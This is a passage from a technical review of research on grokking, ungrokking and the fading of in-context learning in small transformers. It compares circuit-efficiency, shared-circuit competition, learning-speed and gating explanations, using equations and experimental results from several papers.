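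Random answers are a convenient way to study memorisation, but they may overstate the weight norm it needs. In real addition, *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* have the same answer, so a network can store both as one item. Varma and colleagues note that networks may memorise with or without this shortcut, and treat the two as one kind of circuit. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) accounted for the shortcut by giving both orders of a pair the same random answer, and found that larger networks could memorise more of the 12,769 pairs. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also uses random answers, but measures time instead of weight norm, comparing how long transformers take to memorise them with how long they take to generalise on modular division.

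Varma and colleagues also followed the two circuits through one randomly chosen training run that grokked. By step 200, training accuracy was perfect and the weight norm was at its highest. From then until about step 1,500, the norm fell while the logits from both circuits grew, so the network was becoming more efficient overall, possibly by dropping useless weights. Test loss began to fall around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

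The separation of the two circuits in this run is only approximate. Varma and colleagues could isolate the trigonometric part of the logits, but they had no description of how the network memorises, so they counted everything else as memorisation. Both circuits favour the correct answer on training examples, so some of the memorising circuit's contribution probably ended up in the trigonometric part.

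### Ungrokking

The most surprising prediction concerned networks that had already grokked. If training keeps the generalising circuit only because it needs less weight, a network should lose that circuit when memorising needs less. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table, so that they answered every pair correctly, and then continued training them on a small subset of the same pairs.

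When the remaining training set was small enough, test accuracy fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Varma and colleagues named this ungrokking. These networks had already found the general rule, so ungrokking is hard to explain if grokking is slow only because that rule is difficult to find.

Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The theory makes three more specific predictions about ungrokking:

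- Removing examples should be enough, without adding any new ones.
- Test accuracy should drop sharply around the critical dataset size.
- The final test accuracy should not depend on λ.

All three predictions held. The curves of final accuracy against dataset size were nearly identical for different values of λ. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, some involving modular arithmetic and some involving permutations. They also found clear ungrokking in these tasks, and in most of them accuracy dropped at the same dataset size regardless of λ.

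Ungrokking differs from the collapse Prakash observed on an unchanged training set without weight decay. Circuit efficiency does not explain that collapse. When Prakash repeated the experiment on handwritten digits with λ = 0.01, test accuracy dipped slightly and then stayed near its peak for a long time. The theory would predict this if the training set was above the critical size.

The rules that Li and Sreedhar studied in language models also depended on how much the training data supported them, though here what mattered was frequency. A small model had learned from a collection of simple stories to use "an" before vowels. When they changed a growing share of the "an"s in the stories to "a", the model's accuracy at the end of training fell from 96% with no changes to 67%, 49%, 29%, 13% and finally 0%.

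When Li and Sreedhar added sentences supporting the pronoun rule to web text, where models normally lose it, the rule did not recover, even at three times the density found in the stories that sustain it. If the outcome depended only on whether the amount of supporting data passed a threshold, adding enough should have restored the rule. However, these experiments changed the content of the data as well as its amount, and Li and Sreedhar attribute the loss to competition with a more common pattern, without appealing to weight norm.

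### Semi-grokking and the effect of the starting point

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and the theorem allows two outcomes. If κ is 2 or more, the network ends up using only one circuit, so it either groks or doesn't. If κ is below 2, the network should end up with a mixture of both and reach middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues called a late rise to partial test accuracy semi-grokking and looked for it, although their theory didn't guarantee it.

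It was difficult to find. The time to grok rises very steeply as the dataset shrinks, so runs near the critical size take extremely long. The random start also changes the efficiency of both circuits, so the critical size varies between runs. Varma and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks, 10 at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs (about 12% to 16% of the table). They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the critical size and relied on some networks having an unusually inefficient generalising circuit or an unusually efficient memorising one.

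At least 6 of the 200 showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training. One settled at a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at partial accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising completely.

In one run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The weight norm then dropped suddenly, and accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues think the network had found a more efficient version of the generalising circuit, which took longer to learn. They expect that many of the semi-grokked networks would generalise fully with more training. Partial accuracy may therefore be temporary in some runs and permanent in others.

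In the same experiments, a network that started from random weights and reached about 70% test accuracy had trained on about 2,000 pairs, while networks that had grokked and then ungrokked to about 70% needed only 800 to 1,000. This difference complicates the circuit-efficiency account, because the critical size should be about the same in both cases if it depends only on the efficiency of the two circuits.

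The difference comes from which solutions training can find. In a related set of runs on small datasets, networks that started from a grokked solution always reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so a better solution existed that training from scratch didn't reach. Varma and colleagues concluded that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. The theorem describes the combination of circuits that needs the least weight, but training may never reach it.

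Later papers have used similar terms for different thresholds. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) uses "critical data size" for the amount of data at which a language model starts to generalise, and distinguishes this from the point at which two circuits are equally matched. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with about 12,000 weights, measures how much of the table a network must be trained on to grok, and describes the critical dataset size as the mechanism behind this threshold.

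Vaibhav Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put the critical size for modular addition at about 25% of the addition table, because their networks did not grok with less data in runs of up to 30,000 epochs. But Varma and colleagues' network trained on 1,532 pairs, 12% of the table, generalised fully after 18 million epochs. The 25% figure is better read as the least data that produces grokking in a short run.

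The main experiment in *When Data Falls Short* bears on how much the route a network takes matters. The researchers trained a network on addition modulo 113 until it grokked, then used it as a teacher for a second network learning addition modulo 107. In this method, called distillation, the student learns to match both the correct answers and the teacher's probabilities for every answer. With 20% of the pairs as training data, the student generalised quickly, while a network trained without the teacher had not generalised after 30,000 epochs.

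The student generalised without weight decay, and its weight norm kept rising. The researchers took this as evidence that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential to grokking. It is weaker evidence against circuit efficiency, which compares the weight norms two circuits need to produce the same logits and doesn't require the total norm to fall when there is no weight decay. The teacher's probabilities also give the student information that the answers alone don't, so the student isn't solving the problem the theory describes.

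Varma and colleagues considered the theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, since networks can also grok without weight decay. They suggested that ordinary gradient descent may have a similar but weaker tendency towards efficient circuits.

### What the theory predicts for in-context learning

Varma and colleagues, who knew of the work on transient in-context learning before it was published, conjectured in one sentence that circuit efficiency also explains the transience. On this view, an induction head is a generalising circuit, so weight decay should favour it once there is enough data.

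In the labelled-character task, the relevant dataset must be the set of characters, not the set of rows. A network that stores labels needs one association for each character, plus whatever it takes to recognise different drawings of that character. An induction head works for any character, so the weight norm it needs should stay roughly constant as the number of characters grows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an induction head needs a weight norm of 2, while storing labels needs a norm of 1 for 100 characters and 4 for 1,600. With κ = 1.2, a network trained on 100 characters should end up relying on stored labels over its induction head by 8 to 1, and training on 1,600 characters should reverse that ratio.

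The order of learning also matters. Since in-context learning comes first in this task, there are three cases to consider:

- **Many characters, with weight decay.** In-context learning is both quicker to learn and cheaper, so it should appear and then stay. This case resembles the run of the simulation in which the efficient table was not slow to learn and no late change took place.
- **Few characters, with weight decay.** Stored labels are slower to learn but cheaper. In-context learning should appear and then fade, and weight decay itself should drive the fading.
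- **No weight decay.** The theory makes no prediction without some other pressure towards efficient circuits.

The number of characters that separates the first two cases shouldn't depend on λ. There should also be an equivalent of ungrokking, in which a network that has kept its in-context learning loses it if training continues with weight decay on a small enough subset of the same characters.

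Some of the evidence fits the theory, especially the finding that an L2 penalty stopped in-context learning from fading in the runs of Singh and colleagues. The slower decline they saw with more characters is weaker support, because it comes from runs without weight decay, where the theory predicts little, and because it is not a change in the final solution.

A direct test would measure the weight norm that induction heads and stored labels each need to reach the same logits, and repeat the measurement with more characters. Varma and colleagues did the equivalent for modular addition by isolating each circuit. Nobody appears to have published this measurement for in-context learning, or to have tested whether the critical number of characters stays the same as λ changes.

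The closest later work, Nguyen and Reddy's *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), connects regularisation with the loss of in-context learning. In their task, each item has a fixed label of +1 or −1, and a row contains 100 labelled items followed by a copy of one of them. Their network has a single attention head, which can find the matching item and copy its label, followed by a small feed-forward network, which can memorise labels. In long runs, in-context learning faded when they penalised the attention head's weights more heavily than those of the feed-forward network.

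They explained this with a simplified model in which the two parts contribute separately to the logit. After the network has learned to copy labels, the loss is approximately

$$L_{\text{total}} \approx c\,e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda_w}{2}w^2$$

The best value of *w*, the strength of copying, satisfies *w*e^*w* = *c*/λ_w, where λ_w is the penalty on *w* and *c* measures how much the feed-forward network has yet to memorise. Without a penalty, *w* keeps growing and in-context learning lasts. With λ_w = 0.001, a value Nguyen and Reddy used in their simulations, the best *w* falls from about 5.2 when *c* = 1 to about 0.57 when *c* = 0.001 and about 0.01 when *c* = 0.00001.

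In this model, in-context learning fades because memorisation gradually reduces the error that kept copying strong. Memorisation is very slow because copying already accounts for most of the labels, but the penalty on copying remains. As *c* shrinks, the penalty outweighs the benefit of copying.

This seems to go against Varma and colleagues' conjecture, since regularisation causes the fading instead of preventing it. However, in Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model, the penalty on copying was 0.001, while the penalty on the feed-forward network was only 10⁻¹⁰.

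Varma and colleagues' theorem assumes a single λ for all circuits. If each circuit has its own λ, *P*² becomes λ*P*² in the algebra, so a circuit can lose its advantage just because training penalises it more. If two circuits have norms of 1 and 2, the one with the smaller norm loses its whole advantage once its λ is four times the other's. Nguyen and Reddy's result shows that a penalty can remove in-context learning when it falls mainly on the circuit responsible, but it doesn't show which solution is more efficient under an equal penalty.

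Nguyen and Reddy warn that in larger networks it is hard to separate the effects of one overall penalty on different circuits. Unlike Singh and colleagues' networks, their simplified model keeps in-context learning when there is no penalty.

The direction of the change also depends on the task. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), networks trained on labelled characters moved from in-context learning to stored associations, while networks trained to predict points on sine waves moved the opposite way. The sine-wave result looks more like grokking, because the solution that uses the examples in the input appears late. Circuit efficiency could explain both results if the solution that needs less weight norm differs between the tasks, but confirming this would require measuring the weight norm each solution needs.

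Such a measurement might not be possible for every network. In the theorem, each circuit has its own weights and norm, but when two solutions use the same heads, the weight norm of those heads can't be assigned to just one of them. In the two-layer network of *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, the second-layer heads kept doing nearly the same job while the network switched from in-context learning to the hybrid that replaced it, and most of the change took place in the first layer.

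## The competition position: strategies share and contest the same parts of the network

In the circuit-efficiency theory, each solution has its own circuit with its own weights. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes transience to weights that the two solutions share, and weight norm plays no part in its explanation. "Coopetition" is a game theory term for cooperation between rivals.

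### A small network and four tests

The researchers used the labelled-character task with the shortest rows, which had two labelled drawings followed by a query. As in the 2023 work, either solution could answer every training row. The dataset had 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each, and a frozen image network turned the drawings into lists of numbers. The transformer had two layers of eight attention heads, a width of 64 and no feed-forward layers. It trained with Adam, and the published settings include no weight decay.

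The four tests are shorter versions of those from the 2023 experiments. The examples below assume that training always paired X with 23, Y with 24 and Z with 25.

| Test | Example row | In-context learning gives | The hybrid gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context (ICL) | X 0, Y 1, then X | 0 | A guess |
| In-weights (IWL) | Y 24, Z 25, then X | A guess | A guess, because 23 is not in the row |
| Hybrid (CIWL) | Y 23, Z 25, then X | A guess | 23 |
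| Swapped labels (Flip) | X 24, Y 23, then X | 24 | 23 |

The swapped-label test counts the label in the row as correct, so a network that uses only in-context learning gets 100% and one that uses only the hybrid gets 0%. Every test except the in-weights one considers only the network's scores for the two labels in the row, so guessing gives 50%.

In-context learning rose and faded in this small network, as it had in the larger networks of 2023. At the end of training the network scored 98.7% on the hybrid test. On the in-weights test, where any of the 12,800 labels can be the answer, it reached only 0.08% in a run 16 times as long as the main one, compared with about 0.008% for guessing. The network had therefore stored the link between X and 23, but could hardly use it unless 23 was in the row.

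The network did show a trace of pure in-weights learning. With every attention head switched off, it could use only the query, yet it still ranked the correct label above the other candidate 62% of the time. Removing this direct route from input to output, with the heads left on, lowered the score on the hybrid test by only two points.

### One second layer for two solutions

In the fully trained network, the second-layer heads attend from the query to its correct label, regardless of which drawing that label follows, and copy the label to the output. To confirm the copying, the researchers fixed how much each second-layer head attended to each of the two labels, one head at a time. The network's answer followed the attention almost perfectly.

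A one-layer network learned this solution as well as a two-layer network did, though it never learned in context. In the two-layer network, however, the second layer depended heavily on the first. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" at each earlier position, and collects a "value" from the positions whose keys match. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys lowered accuracy on the hybrid test from 98.7% to 57.5%. Removing its contribution to the values lowered accuracy to 59.3%, while removing its contribution to the queries lowered it by only about three points.

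Induction heads depend on the first layer in the same way, and this similarity explains why a solution that could use one layer uses two. During the in-context phase, first-layer heads at each label attend to the drawing just before it. Later in training, they attend to the label itself. In the row X 23, Y 24, the position of 23 then holds information only from 23, so any link between 23 and X must come from the weights.

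Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues think the first layer learns to turn each label into something like a standard picture of its character, although they couldn't check this directly. The second layer can then keep doing the same job, finding the label whose attached character looks like the query and copying it. The only difference is that the attached character now comes from the weights instead of the row.

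They tested this by combining halves of the network saved at different times in the same run:

- **Late second layer, earlier first layer.** They put the second layer and output weights from the end of training into every earlier copy. Except at the very start, the combined networks behaved like the originals, including the rise and fall of in-context learning.
- **Early first layer, later second layer.** They took the first layer and the input weights from one moment and put them into all later copies. The network's behaviour then stayed as it had been at that moment.

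The second layer from a network that no longer learned in context could still support in-context learning, provided the first layer came from the right time in training. This is strong evidence that the switch happens in the first layer, because it comes from changing the network and not just from looking at its attention patterns.

It is less clear how eight heads hold links for 12,800 characters. Sharper attention to the labels improved each second-layer head acting alone, but often made the network worse when all the heads were active. The researchers suggest that the heads store the links jointly, in overlapping form, but call the evidence preliminary.

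### Why in-context learning appears at all

If training ends at the hybrid, it isn't obvious why the network learns anything else first. To test whether in-context learning does better without competition, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues gave the characters new random labels in every row, so that only in-context learning could solve the task. Learning stalled on a long plateau, whereas in-context learning had appeared quickly on the standard rows, where the hybrid also works.

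The second layer accounts for the difference. When the researchers fixed the second layer and output weights at their values from the end of a standard run, a network trained on the in-context-only rows learned fast. But a standard run passes through an in-context phase, and its second layer might have kept something from that phase. To rule this out, they instead used the second layer of a network trained on rows that only the hybrid could solve. Layers saved between about 10 million and 32 million training rows still allowed in-context learning to form. Those saved earlier did not yet support it, and those saved later had probably become too specialised.

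For in-context learning to appear, the hybrid must also be unfinished. Networks moved early from the hybrid-only rows to the standard rows went through a temporary phase of in-context learning, while those moved late never did. In-context learning therefore appears because it lowers the loss, needs a second layer that training towards the hybrid is already building, and becomes usable before the hybrid is complete.

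The researchers also ruled out two other explanations. The first was that the network has to learn in context before it can reach the hybrid. When they stopped the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, which blocked in-context learning, the hybrid developed much as before. The second was that the random starting weights happened to contain most of an induction circuit. In the main run, three first-layer heads supplied the attention to the previous token. When the researchers trained again from the same starting weights with those three heads switched off, in-context learning still appeared, only slightly later.

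These findings come from a narrow setting. In two-layer attention-only networks, in-context learning appeared only when the network could learn its own code for each position in the row, and not with either of two common fixed schemes. Adding feed-forward layers made little difference with 20 drawings per character, but with five drawings, in-context learning faded and then returned. The researchers could not say where such networks would finally settle, and based their main analysis on the attention-only ones.

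### A loss function with four vectors

To show that these ingredients are enough to produce transience, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues replaced the network with four lists of numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and trained them by gradient descent on

$$L = \Big(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\Big)\times\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

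The starred vectors are fixed targets. The symbol ⊗ stands for the table of all products that take one number from each vector.

The first squared distance is the error of the in-context solution, made up of *a*, *b* and *c*. The second is the error of the hybrid, made up of *d*, *b* and *c*. Each table matches its target only when all three of its vectors do, just as a circuit works only when all its parts are in place.

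**The shared vectors.** Both solutions use *b* and *c*, which stand for the second layer. Progress on *b* and *c* helps both solutions.

The loss multiplies the two solutions' errors, so it can fall if either solution works. This corresponds to rows that the network can answer in two ways.

The first bracket can't fall below the offset μ, even when the in-context solution is perfect, so only a perfect hybrid brings the product to zero.

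The last term, the competition term, is zero if either *a* or *d* is zero, and positive otherwise. It represents a limit in the first layer, whose heads can't attend fully to both the previous token and the current one. The constant α sets the term's strength.

The researchers made the vectors *a*, *b* and *c* 20 numbers long and *d* 160 numbers long, because longer vectors take longer to learn, and set both μ and α to 0.1. In the simulation, the error of the in-context solution dropped quickly, then later rose as the hybrid took over.

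After *a* has reached its target, the offset keeps the formula's first bracket at 0.1, so improving *d* still lowers the loss, though slowly. Once *d* is nearly right, the second error is close to zero and the product stays small whatever the value of *a*. The competition term still penalises *a*, so *a* shrinks to zero.

Nguyen and Reddy's model of fading has the same structure, but it penalises copying through ordinary regularisation, which applies at all times. The competition term applies to *a* only to the extent that *d* has grown, so fading in the competition model needs no weight decay.

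The researchers built transience into the model by choosing μ above zero and making *d* long, so the simulation doesn't show that real networks work this way. But the hybrid's error also rose briefly when the in-context solution was nearly complete, which they hadn't built in, and when they rechecked the real transformer's loss, they found the same small rise. Some simulated runs never left the initial plateau.

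### Identical drawings make in-context learning last

With μ = 0 in the simulation, the quicker solution won and stayed instead, and *d* shrank to zero. This suggested that in-context learning would persist in a real network if it could become as accurate as the hybrid.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues looked for the reason the induction head was less accurate. It has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character, and that drawing varies from row to row, whereas the hybrid matches the query with a label that never varies. The researchers therefore changed the rows so that the matching drawing was the same image as the query. Each character still had 20 drawings, so the hybrid's task was as hard as before.

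In the two-layer network, in-context learning now appeared and stayed, with accuracy on the swapped-label test settling at 100%. The researchers repeated the experiment in the 12-layer set-up of 2023, which has feed-forward layers and eight labelled drawings per row, and made all three drawings of the query's character identical to the query. In-context learning again showed no sign of declining. This comparison is weaker, because with ordinary drawings in-context learning fades much more slowly in the large network and had not fully faded when the runs ended.

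This is the best evidence for the competition account, because the model predicted a result the researchers had not yet seen. The 2023 explanation was that an attention match can never be completely certain. This result makes that explanation more specific, because the match is least certain when the two images differ.

This doesn't rule out circuit efficiency, because an exact match might also let an induction head reach a given logit with less weight norm, and nobody measured the norms. Text may be closer to the identical-image case than to the original one, since a repeated word enters a language model as the same token each time, although its meaning can vary with the context.

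### Accounts based on learning speed

In the toy model, in-context learning appears only because it is quicker to learn. Nguyen and Reddy had already developed a theory of such a race for a task in which the network sees 100 labelled items followed by a copy of one of them. Networks trained on far fewer than about 10,000 different items memorised the labels, while those trained on far more learned in context. Near the threshold, runs with different random initialisations ended up with one ability or the other, rarely something in between.

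Nguyen and Reddy found that the network had enough room to memorise but was too slow at it. In their simplified model, the part that copies labels and the part that memorises them affect each other only through the loss. When one part gets a label right, it leaves less error for the other to learn from.

Let *q* be the average probability that the memorising part still gives to the wrong label. It starts at one half and falls as memorisation proceeds. The copying part learns at a rate proportional to *q*, so in-context learning appears only if

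$$2\int_0^\infty q(t)\,dt > T$$

where *T* is the number of steps that copying would need if the network memorised nothing. The left side measures how long memorising takes. If the network memorises everything first, *q* reaches zero too early and copying never develops.

Nguyen and Reddy measured the left side in separate experiments on the memorising part. It was finite for every dataset they tested, up to 50,000 items, and grew roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7. *T* grows in proportion to the row length, so the threshold number of items should grow as the row length to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41. *T* also depends exponentially on one of the starting weights, so small differences between random starts can change the outcome, which explains the split near the threshold.

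The theory also explains some effects of skewed data. If item frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent *s* no greater than 1, rare items make up most of the remaining error and the network never finishes memorising them. The left side then has no limit, so in-context learning always appears eventually.

This theory is better at explaining why in-context learning appears than why it fades, since fading in Nguyen and Reddy's networks required a heavier penalty on the attention head. In their model, memorising can only slow in-context learning, because the parts of the network responsible for each share no weights. In the coopetition account, by contrast, a partly formed hybrid strategy speeds up in-context learning in the two-layer network of Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues.

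### Competing algorithms for Markov chains

The Markov-chain experiments focus more on which solution has the lower loss. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains. Each chain had ten states and its own transition probabilities, and every training sequence was new.

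A network can solve this task by inference or by retrieval. With inference, it counts how often each state has followed the current one in the sequence, which works for any chain. With retrieval, it works out which of the training chains probably produced the sequence and uses that chain's stored probabilities. Each approach has a cruder version that counts single states instead of pairs, so there are four algorithms.

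Retrieval is more accurate than counting for a training chain. A sequence of 512 steps visits each state only about 50 times, so counting gives rough estimates, while a stored table is exact once the network has identified the chain. Retrieval gives wrong answers for a new chain.

Park, Lubana and colleagues found that a weighted mix of the four algorithms reproduced the network's predictions almost perfectly at every stage of training. With 64 chains, inference from pairs dominated first, and after about 1,000 steps retrieval from pairs gradually replaced it. Mixture weights calculated using only the training chains also predicted how the error on new chains would fall and then rise. After the return to retrieval, they could reconstruct the training chains' probability tables from the feed-forward neurons, which they couldn't do during the inference phase. They argue that the solution with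 the lower training loss eventually takes over, even if the network takes longer to find it.

A network four times wider also needed 16 times as many chains, about 1,000, for inference to appear. Park, Lubana and colleagues concluded that wider networks learn to retrieve sooner, which leaves less time for inference to develop.

A weighted mix describes a network's outputs, and two different circuits could produce the same outputs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits on the same kind of task. Inference from pairs uses an induction head. For retrieval, the second attention layer averages information from the whole sequence into a summary that identifies the chain, and a feed-forward block turns the summary into predictions. When they replaced one sequence's summary with that of a sequence from another chain,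 the network predicted according to the other chain.

In both circuits, the first attention layer attends to the previous state. The network therefore keeps this layer when it moves from inference to retrieval, and the second layer changes from matching to averaging. Which layer the two solutions share depends on the task. In the labelled-character network, the second layer stays the same and the first changes.

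Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains:

- **Below about 94 chains**, the network memorises before an induction head can form.
- **Between about 94 and 7,000**, an induction head forms first, and the network later moves to retrieval.
- **Above about 7,000**, the network should keep the induction head indefinitely, because it can't store that many chains.

They attribute the lower threshold to learning speed. When they slowed only the induction circuit's learning, the threshold roughly doubled, and when they helped the network memorise by giving it the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. Slowing the learning doesn't change the network's possible solutions or their efficiency, so a theory based only on the efficiency of the finished solutions would not predict the shift.

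The evidence for the upper threshold is less direct. The induction head lasted longer as the number of chains increased, and Gibson and colleagues estimated the number at which it would never disappear. A second estimate, based on the share of chains the network had memorised, put the threshold at about 5,000 chains. The upper threshold is the closer counterpart of Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size, since both concern the solution that remains after very long training. But Gibson and colleagues attribute their threshold to limited storage, while Varma and colleagues attribute theirs to weight norm.

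An earlier workshop paper on mixtures of Markov chains, *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning*, gives two general conditions for fading. There must be a solution that fits the training data better but more narrowly, and gradient descent must be able to reach it.

### How stored associations delay induction heads

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for how much stored knowledge slows in-context learning. In its task, the network predicts the second item of a pair. Common items usually have the same partner, as "Alan" might usually be followed by "Turing", but sometimes have a different one in a particular text. Rare items have no partner the network could have stored.

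In their two-layer attention-only network, the stored associations formed first. After that, the gradient for the induction head fell to a fraction

$$r + (1-r)\,v$$

of its normal size, where *r* is the share of rare items and *v* is how often a common item has an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the fraction is 19%. Only the cases that the stored associations get wrong still drive the learning of the induction head. Repeating the relevant pair several times in the input increases the gradient in proportion, as long as the input contains many other pairs. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that bursty rows favour in-context learning.

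The formula is exact only for an idealised network with a very large vocabulary and fully formed stored associations. It also describes the delay of in-context learning, not its disappearance, because the rare items always require an induction head.

Musat and colleagues also studied competition between induction heads, using a three-layer network with one head per layer. Such a network can build an induction circuit from any two of its layers, and they mapped which circuit formed from different starting weights. The boundary was sharp between circuits that used the same layer for different jobs, and gradual between the two circuits that used the first layer in the same way. This supports the idea that solutions help each other when they use a shared component in the same way and compete when they use it differently.

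### What this changes in the comparison with grokking

On the competition account, the late stage of transience looks less like memorisation. A grokked network that ungroks answers from stored sums alone, whereas the two-layer network still reads its input to see which labels are available after in-context learning fades. It can no longer learn a new pairing from the row, but this is a narrower loss than "grokking in reverse" suggests.

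In Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, the memorising circuit comes first because it is quicker to learn, and it doesn't depend on the generalising circuit. In the labelled-character task, however, the early solution (in-context learning) unexpectedly depends partly on the late one (the hybrid). Networks struggled to learn in context when the hybrid wasn't available, but developed the hybrid easily when in-context learning was blocked. In-context learning is therefore partly a by-product of training towards the hybrid.

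The change also differs from the one Nanda and colleagues saw in modular addition, where the network built a second circuit and then removed the first. Here the network keeps half of the circuit and gradually repurposes the other half, which fits the slow decline of in-context learning.

Even so, the toy model could describe a shift in either direction. It contains a quick solution and a slower one with a lower final loss, and either could be the one that generalises. If the quick solution memorises and the slow one generalises, the same curves look like grokking. This could also explain why networks trained on sine waves in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* moved towards in-context learning, although nobody has compared the speed and final loss of the two solutions there.

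The part of the account about a shared second layer applies less widely, since Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer transformer also lost in-context learning when its attention head had the heavier penalty.

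## Positions based on data, complexity and underfitting

Other explanations of transience don't trace circuits, but compare how well the two solutions predict and how much a network has to learn before it can use each one. The simplest idea is that a stored label becomes more reliable than a copied one once the network has seen the item often enough. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models this idea mathematically and tests it on small transformers and one commercial language model.

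### Rare items become familiar

The model combines two predictors. The stored predictor uses only the query and keeps a separate estimate of the label for every item. The copying predictor, a simplified induction head, uses only the row. It averages the labels there, with more weight on items that resemble the query. A gate then sets a share *s* for each input:

$$\text{prediction} = s\times\text{stored} + (1-s)\times\text{copied}$$

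The stored predictor improves with experience. If there are *C* possible labels and the network has seen an item *n* times, the loss it could still remove by seeing more examples is roughly

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln n}{n}$$

The copying predictor has a floor below which its loss can't fall. It always gives some weight to every label in the row, including those that belong to other classes. If *k* of the *L* labels in the row are of that kind, its loss is at least

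$$\frac{k\,(1-\epsilon C)}{k+(L-k)\,e^{2\sqrt{B}}}+\epsilon\,(C-1)$$

Here *B* limits how sharply the predictor can separate similar items from dissimilar ones, and ε is a small constant that keeps the loss finite.

In the paper's example, a row holds eight labelled items, there are ten possible labels, *B* is 1, ε is 0.001, and an item has its usual label 99.9% of the time. If one label in the row belongs to another class, the copying predictor's loss can't go below about 0.028. The stored predictor's loss approaches about 0.010 and, by the formula above, drops below 0.028 after the network has seen the item about 1,900 times. For a rare item, copying is therefore better early in training and storing is better later. For common items, storing becomes better much sooner.

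The training loss roughly indicates which predictor would do better on new data, which a real network can't check directly. If every training row is new, the network predicts each label before learning from that row, so each row tests it on new data. Chan, Chen and colleagues proved that when ordinary gradient-based methods train the gate and the stored predictor, the average loss ends up no worse than that of the best stored predictor. For each input, the best gate picks whichever predictor has had the lower total loss.

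### Testing the gating model

Their main experiments used artificial data with five common and five rare classes, and 90% of the queries came from the common classes. Each row held one labelled item and a query, and in 90% of rows the labelled item belonged to the query's class. They also trained two reference networks, one on rows where the labelled item never helped and one on rows where it always did, and used their errors to measure how hard storing and copying were at each dataset size.

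In-context learning disappeared at about the dataset size where the storing network caught up with the copying one. It disappeared at smaller sizes for common classes than for rare ones, so at some sizes the network recalled the labels of common classes and copied those of rare ones. When the researchers doubled the noise in the items, the storing network never caught up, and in-context learning stayed. With 95 rare classes instead of five, in-context learning disappeared only at larger dataset sizes.

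Each point in these results is a separate network trained on between 64 and about a million rows, so most of the results show an effect of dataset size, not a change within one run. To study change over time, the researchers followed three runs on handwritten characters, 20 common and 1,603 rare. In every run, in-context learning rose and then fell for the rare characters and never appeared for the common ones. Each rare character had been the query about 200 times after 100,000 steps, while each common one had reached that number within roughly the first 200 steps.

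One result goes against the model. When the drawings were very noisy, the storing network never did better than the copying one, yet the transformer still lost in-context learning as the dataset grew. The researchers called this their most surprising case.

They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live. Half the names and cities were invented. They then put a contradicting sentence before each question, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg". The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, gave the memorised city twice, and gave some other answer twice. When the contradicting sentence named a well-known city such as Toronto, the fine-tuned model almost always followed it. New memories can therefore override the input, but the fine-tuning questions contained no context,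 so this differs from training in which memorisation and in-context learning both work throughout.

### When both solutions can be perfect

In most of these experiments, one row in ten had no useful context. The model can answer those rows only from stored knowledge, which gives stored knowledge a lasting advantage. In the task of Singh and colleagues, every row contains the answer, so both predictors could in principle reach zero error. A gate that selects the predictor with the lower error would then favor neither.

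The outcome then depends on which predictor is slightly better at a given point in training. This is hard to measure because a transformer trained only on rows that contain the answer may start storing labels. When Chan, Chen and colleagues trained on 10 million rows that always contained the answer, in-context learning never faded on the artificial data, where each row held a single labelled item, so copying required no search. On handwritten characters with two labelled drawings per row, it weakened after a few million steps but did not vanish.

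Small differences in the data can break the tie between copying a label from the context and storing it in the weights. Suppose there are two labels and each item shows its less usual label 10% of the time. If the label in the context and the correct answer vary independently, copying is wrong 18% of the time and storing only 10%. If they always vary together, copying is never wrong and storing is still wrong 10% of the time. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found that in-context learning persists when the drawing in the context is identical to the one the model must label. This also fits the gating model, because identical drawings remove a source of error that affects only copying.

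The paper doesn't discuss grokking or weight decay. Its model makes grokking and transience look more alike, since in both the network ends up with the solution that predicts better on new examples of the kind it trained on. But the model can't produce the long memorising phase of grokking. The gate works because each training row is new, whereas a grokking network trains on the same sums at every step, and its loss on them doesn't indicate which solution would do better on other sums.

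Weight norm enters the model only through *B*, which limits the size of the copying predictor's attention weights. Raising *B* from 1 to 4 in the example above lowers the floor from 0.028 to about 0.012. Shrinking the attention weights would therefore make copying worse and make the fading happen earlier. This agrees with Nguyen and Reddy's experiments with a heavier penalty on the attention head.

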